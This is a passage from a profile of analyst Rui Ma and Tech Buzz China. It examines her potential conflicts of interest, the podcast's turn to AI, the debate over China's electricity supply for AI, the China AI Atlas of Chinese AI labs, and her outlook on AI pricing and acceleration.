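Ma sells analysis of technology companies and also invests in some. Her host biography at The China Project mentioned her angel investing and advisory work but didn't name the startups or funds, so listeners couldn't tell from it whether an episode discussed a company or fund she was involved with.

ChinaFile reports that she also runs the TBC Syndicate, which backs startups worldwide that have links to Chinese technology or take ideas from it. In a typical syndicate, the organiser finds startups and the members decide whether to invest in each one. The organiser often keeps part of any profit. ChinaFile does not name the syndicate's investments or describe its terms.

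Direct conflicts of interest were probably rare on the podcast, since it mostly covered companies worth billions of dollars and Ma invested in very young ones. A more general bias is easier to imagine, because a frequent theme of the show was that Chinese ideas are worth copying, and someone who backs startups inspired by Chinese technology gains if other investors come to believe this.

The trips also gave companies some leverage, because Tech Buzz China needed them to host visits and a company that disliked an episode could refuse. The hosts had been willing to criticise companies before the first trip. They covered alleged fake reviews at the travel site Mafengwo and corruption at the drone maker DJI, and Ma said in the 2019 call that Baidu had destroyed its users' trust with paid search results. But these examples are weak evidence of how the business behaved once it depended on access.

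The ban on company representatives was the clearest safeguard Ma described, but it had limits. One guest on the Xiaohongshu episode was the marketing chief of Parklu, an influencer marketing platform that had Xiaohongshu as a client. The notes disclosed the relationship, but he still had a commercial reason to speak well of the company. Episode 84 departed further from the ban by having Gary Liu, chief executive of the *South China Morning Post*, discuss his own company's report on the Chinese internet. The newspaper belonged to Alibaba, one of the podcast's most frequent subjects.

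The hosts sometimes mentioned connections to the companies they discussed. They told listeners about the role of Ma's former firm in the Renren listing, and when they discussed Baidu, Ma said that Kaiser Kuo, one of the show's producers, had once worked there. In the 2026 newsletter, Tech Buzz China thanked two groups for their help and described them as "collaborators, not sponsors". This establishes that the groups did not pay for the coverage, but not whether Ma or her syndicate owns shares in the companies covered.

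## How AI became the main subject

The podcast covered AI from its first year, as one theme among many. Episode 8, in 2018, was about Lu Qi's departure from Baidu. Lu, a former Microsoft executive, had joined the search company in January 2017 to lead its move into AI and announced the departure 16 months later. Episode 28 discussed ByteDance as an AI company. ByteDance owns Toutiao and TikTok, which use software rather than editors to choose what each user sees.

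In 2020, episode 72 covered TikTok's algorithm with Eugene Wei, a technology writer and former product executive. Wei had argued in an essay that summer that TikTok infers people's tastes from what they watch rather than whom they know, so it could succeed in countries its Chinese engineers hardly understood.

Ma was also a mentor at the AI accelerator Zeroth.ai for part of this period. The best-known AI products of those years mostly ranked and recommended things people had made. Software that could write reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

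### After ChatGPT

Baidu and Alibaba had already released rival chatbots when Ma discussed AI in Analyse Asia's *The Evolution of Tech Giants in China 2023 with Rui Ma* (2023). The host, Bernard Leong, was puzzled that Chinese companies had not been first, after years of predictions that China would become an AI superpower. Ma had asked "a couple of people" connected with leading Chinese labs the same question. The "universal answer", she said, was that OpenAI itself "probably had no idea what was going to happen". Generative AI had needed heavy investment before anyone knew what it would produce.

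This account of why companies hesitated is plausible, but it comes from a few people who have a reason to prefer it, because it makes their rival's success look partly like luck. It also doesn't explain why an American lab took the gamble and Chinese labs did not.

Ma then went to work in AI. When Leong (2026) asked in *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma* what she had been doing since 2023, Ma said she had spent two years at a "very small" AI startup in Silicon Valley, overseeing sales and some operations. She did not name the company in her answer.

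The company where Ma did the sales work was most likely Alphawatch.AI. The Why Podcast's *Tech in China* (2023), released on 5 October, introduced her as Alphawatch's chief operating officer. NFX's *Investing Profile* lists her in that job and as an adviser to the company, but also as chief business officer for North America at Speakly AI, which says it sells AI tools to retail banks (Speakly AI, 2025). The Speakly title fits the sales work slightly better, but NFX gives no dates for either job. Alphawatch is more likely because the podcast places her there in the right period, though no source confirms that it was the company.

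Alphawatch started in San Francisco in 2022 and sells a research platform to hedge funds and private equity firms, according to Craft's *AlphaWatch AI*. In May 2023 it opened its chatbot to everyone. Product Hunt's *Alphawatch AI* (2023) describes an assistant with access to filings, transcripts, research and news on more than 3,000 companies. An analyst can ask such a tool a question in ordinary language and get an answer drawn from documents that would take hours to read. Ma was once a junior banker, and junior bankers did much of that reading themselves.

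Tech Buzz China's research shifted toward AI over the same years. Looking back, Ma told Leong that in 2023 "probably still at least half" of it concerned e-commerce and related platforms, such as those that sell local services online. By her estimate, it now covers almost only AI, robotics, some new energy, and semiconductors related to AI. She pointed out that the companies now going public come from these same industries, which matters because Tech Buzz China's customers are investors.

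The newsletter's larger projects also shifted toward AI. Tech Buzz China profiled DeepSeek in March 2025, surveyed China's consumer AI apps that October, and covered the country's chip strategy in January 2026. According to Shao in *Investment themes from China's internet era to AI era*, Ma has also advised AI companies and founded an AI school for young people.

### The energy post

In late July 2025, Ma took a group of AI founders and investors from Silicon Valley, Europe and India to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. They also met Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, venture capital firms, and startups less than a year old, according to Jiang's *What Silicon Valley Learned in Shanghai* (2025).

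On her return, Ma wrote on X that "everywhere we went, people treated energy availability as a given" and that people in China considered it a "solved problem". She credited state investment in sources from advanced hydropower to new kinds of nuclear plant, and contrasted China with the United States, where the growth of AI had become linked to arguments over the grid. Her evidence was what people in the industry assumed. Those assumptions are useful to know because companies plan around them, but she had not measured the power supply.

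The post went viral, and the press drew stronger conclusions from it than she had. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), a Fortune article, adds in its headline that "the race may already be over", but it quotes nobody who says so, and Ma is the only returning traveller it quotes. She told Roytburg that she was not an energy expert. Tom's Hardware's *AI experts warn that China is miles ahead of the US* also opens with her post and calls her an analyst of Chinese technology.

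Specialists largely agree with her about the amount of power available. David Fishman, who studies China's electricity industry, told Roytburg that the country has always had at least 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically have a margin of 15%. That figure probably overstates China's advantage, because solar panels count towards capacity even at night. In 2021, many provinces had power cuts when coal ran short, despite the nominal surplus.

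Forecasts of how much electricity AI will need vary widely. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what data centres worldwide will need. That puts worldwide data centre demand at about 133 gigawatts. But Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology, interviewed by Dialogue Earth, expects Chinese data centres alone to need about 105. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, given how much of the world's computing is in the United States. Even so, Wang's figure is only about a quarter of the surplus Goldman projects.

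Gao Xing, a utilities analyst at China Securities, thinks fears of widespread shortages are overblown. AI might add 50 to 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or at most about 1% of national consumption, Gao told Global Neighbours. Consumption grows by around 5%, or 500 billion kilowatt-hours, each year. By Gao's numbers, AI would still account for a tenth to a fifth of that growth, which is enough that planners would have to consider it.

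The objections concern whether China can get the power to where companies need it and turn it into AI. A couple of weeks after the post, Ma wrote that she considered both generation and transmission solved. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* gives reasons to doubt that transmission is. Much of China's wind and solar power is in the west, far from the eastern cities that use it. In the first half of 2025, the grid did not take 6.6% of solar output, up from 3.9% a year earlier, and in Tibet the share was 34%.

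The government has encouraged companies to build data centres in the west instead, but connections to the east have proved too slow for AI services that must respond immediately. Some of these centres use as little as 20% of their capacity. China has also been slower than the United States to bring new computing power online, which Reuters takes as a sign that American limits on chip exports still constrain it. This evidence suggests that Ma was right that electricity is not holding Chinese AI back, but that the headline writers were wrong to treat that as a winning advantage.

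Ma came closer to this view herself in late 2025. *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently* said that China had solved the problem "at least for the near term", a qualification missing from the Fortune and Tom's Hardware articles. She argued that America needs more power generation, while China needs more efficient chips. Most of the article is her translation of a piece by Weijin Research, with her own summary at the top. It also advertised a January 2026 investor trip focused on energy.

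Huawei's large computing system, the CloudMatrix 384, delivers about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but uses 3.9 times the electricity, so each calculation takes about 2.3 times as much. Cheaper power offsets part of this. With subsidies, data centres that use Chinese chips can pay under 5.6 cents a kilowatt-hour in some inland provinces, while American industry pays 9.1 cents on average. At those prices, electricity for the same calculation costs about 1.4 times as much in China.

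Ma's summary correctly gives this as about 140% of the American cost, but the translated text below it mistakenly says China uses "about 140% more electricity". The result also depends heavily on the subsidy. Weijin puts a big cloud company's yearly bill for a one-gigawatt data centre at 8 to 9 billion yuan. If the centre runs at full power all year, that is about one yuan a kilowatt-hour, more than twice the subsidised price. At that price, the same computation would cost over three times as much as in the United States.

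### Robots and later trips

A five-day trip in September 2025 took investors to Beijing, Shanghai, Hefei and Shenzhen. Ma wrote in a post in Reletter's *Rui’s Substack* that she had expected to come home with observations about individual companies. Her later writing focuses more on the environment around the companies. In a 2026 Tech Buzz China post on humanoid robots, which draws on that trip and the one in January, she describes a loop in which investors, factories, suppliers, customers and local governments all push in the same direction.

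She admits in the same note that there is "plenty of waste and hype" and that the robots are limited. But businesses already buy and rent them, and she thinks using them shows which services and business models work. Reuters reports that China has more than 150 makers of humanoid robots and that officials have warned of a bubble. She and the officials could both be right, because companies can learn a lot from products even if investors lose most of their money.

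*WAIC 2026* (Tech Buzz China and Ma, 2026) returned to the theme after the next Shanghai conference, saying that "ecosystem" had become a cliché in Chinese technology but was "still the most accurate description of what's happening". Ma told Leong in October that she was spending two to four weeks of every quarter in China and would go again in December.

### The China AI Atlas

On 29 May 2026, Tech Buzz China published its largest piece of AI research, the China AI Atlas. This free interactive guide to the country's AI labs has profiles of researchers and their careers, along with information on investors and model prices. It covers ten labs that are still trying to build leading general-purpose models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, and the teams at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and Meituan. Two more have stopped trying. Baichuan turned to healthcare, and Alibaba took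 over 01.AI's model and infrastructure teams.

About 63% of the researchers in the Atlas have what Tech Buzz China calls a "China-school signal", and DeepSeek's core research team studied entirely in China. Tech Buzz China concludes that the talent pool is "overwhelmingly home-grown". The 63% figure alone doesn't support so strong a claim. More than a third of the researchers have no recorded link to a Chinese school, and someone with a first degree from Beijing and a doctorate from Stanford would presumably count among the 63%.

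Other evidence supports the argument. The largest overseas connection is Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing and has a mostly Chinese staff. The number of people earning AI doctorates in China has grown about 7.9 times since 2015, to some 605 in 2025, and around 79% of graduates stay in the country.

Chinese researchers who go abroad tend to return after seven to ten years, so Tech Buzz China attributes the low return rate among recent graduates abroad to timing. That may be right, but it depends on people who left recently behaving like those who left a decade ago, when both countries treated Chinese researchers differently.

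Where others would rank the labs, the company compares them on five questions:

- **Distribution:** does the lab have its own way to reach users?
- **Commercialisation:** how does it earn money?
- **Compute:** what computing power can it get?
- **Talent:** who works there, and where did they train?
- **Parent platform:** does it belong to a larger technology company?

The free half of the post introducing the Atlas covers only the first. Five of the ten labs belong to companies whose apps hundreds of millions of people already open every day. The other five have to find an audience, win business customers one at a time, or sell through another company's cloud service.

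ByteDance's video model, Seedance, accounts for over 80% of China's AI video market, measured by daily computing use. People use it inside CapCut, a video editor they already have, and then post the results on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where ByteDance can see what viewers like. But WeChat, Taobao and Alipay all restricted ByteDance's Doubao assistant when it tried to act for users inside those apps.

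Tech Buzz China applied the same reasoning to the market's reaction to DeepSeek's V4 model. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026, and within hours shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by about 9%, though the Hong Kong market rose that day. Investors seemed to conclude that one release had changed the competitive order, although V4 came only fourteenth on Code Arena, which ranks models on programming, behind models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba.

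The company thought it mattered more that V4 showed Huawei's chips could run a model of that size. Chinese labs are all short of computing power, so they all stood to gain. J.P. Morgan also called the sell-off an overreaction.

The argument about chips is sound, but the shareholders may still have been right. The same post reports that DeepSeek soon announced a 75% price cut for V4 Pro from 1 June. Zhipu lost more than 12 times its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to Reuters, and it and MiniMax are among the five labs without a large app of their own. A cheap model that is nearly as good can hurt such companies whatever its rank, and more chips for everyone may push prices down further.

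Tech Buzz China is open about the weakness of its data. Its *China AI Atlas* calls itself "an alpha research product, not a finished database" and warns that public CVs, press reports and company disclosures vary in quality. Tech Buzz China's *Key takeaways* asks readers to treat the counts as "directional", meaning they show a tendency more than an exact number. The model prices come from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and can differ from what the labs charge in China.

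Tech Buzz China's *Research log* also shows some of the sources, and one week's entries all came from a single Chinese news outlet, 36Kr. The Atlas is therefore a good guide to who works where and who owns what, but a figure such as 63% describes the people its compilers could find, not Chinese AI researchers in general.

### Her outlook in October 2026

Ma told Leong that China is trying to reach intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase from the early days of nuclear power. She gave mainly economic reasons. Chinese customers have lower incomes and care a great deal about price, and manufacturing is a much larger part of the economy, so AI has to be cheap enough to put into factories and machines. In the introduction, Leong sums up Ma's view of the cause as "brutal domestic competition rather than an export plan".

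The state of the market fits that explanation. Reuters describes Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance as in a race to the bottom on prices, and Shao wrote in notes on an earlier conversation with Ma that "willingness to pay" for language models "isn't there". Low prices help the factories that use the models but leave the labs with little income to fund the next generation.

Ma does not think the Chinese government sees this as a failure. She said it is "not looking to build a multi-trillion dollar AI behemoth". In her interpretation, it wants the companies with the best technology to avoid going bankrupt too early, and it wants that technology to spread widely, at falling prices, on equipment that foreign governments cannot cut off. There must be some limit to how far it wants prices to fall, since Beijing has been trying to curb what Chinese commentators call "involution", competition so fierce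 that nobody makes money.

On AI in general, Ma called herself a "techno-optimist". She had just taken an online quiz that labelled her a "defensive accelerationist". The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2023 he proposed speeding up technology while favouring the kinds that protect, such as better computer security or pandemic defences, over the kinds that attack. He also argued that AI calls for unusual caution.

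Ma defined the label more loosely, saying it "apparently" meant that she favoured acceleration, though not because she believed AI would "take over and destroy the world". She welcomes faster progress because she expects AI to be far more useful as a defence against "bad actors" and as a way to solve other problems. She did not estimate in these remarks how dangerous AI might become.
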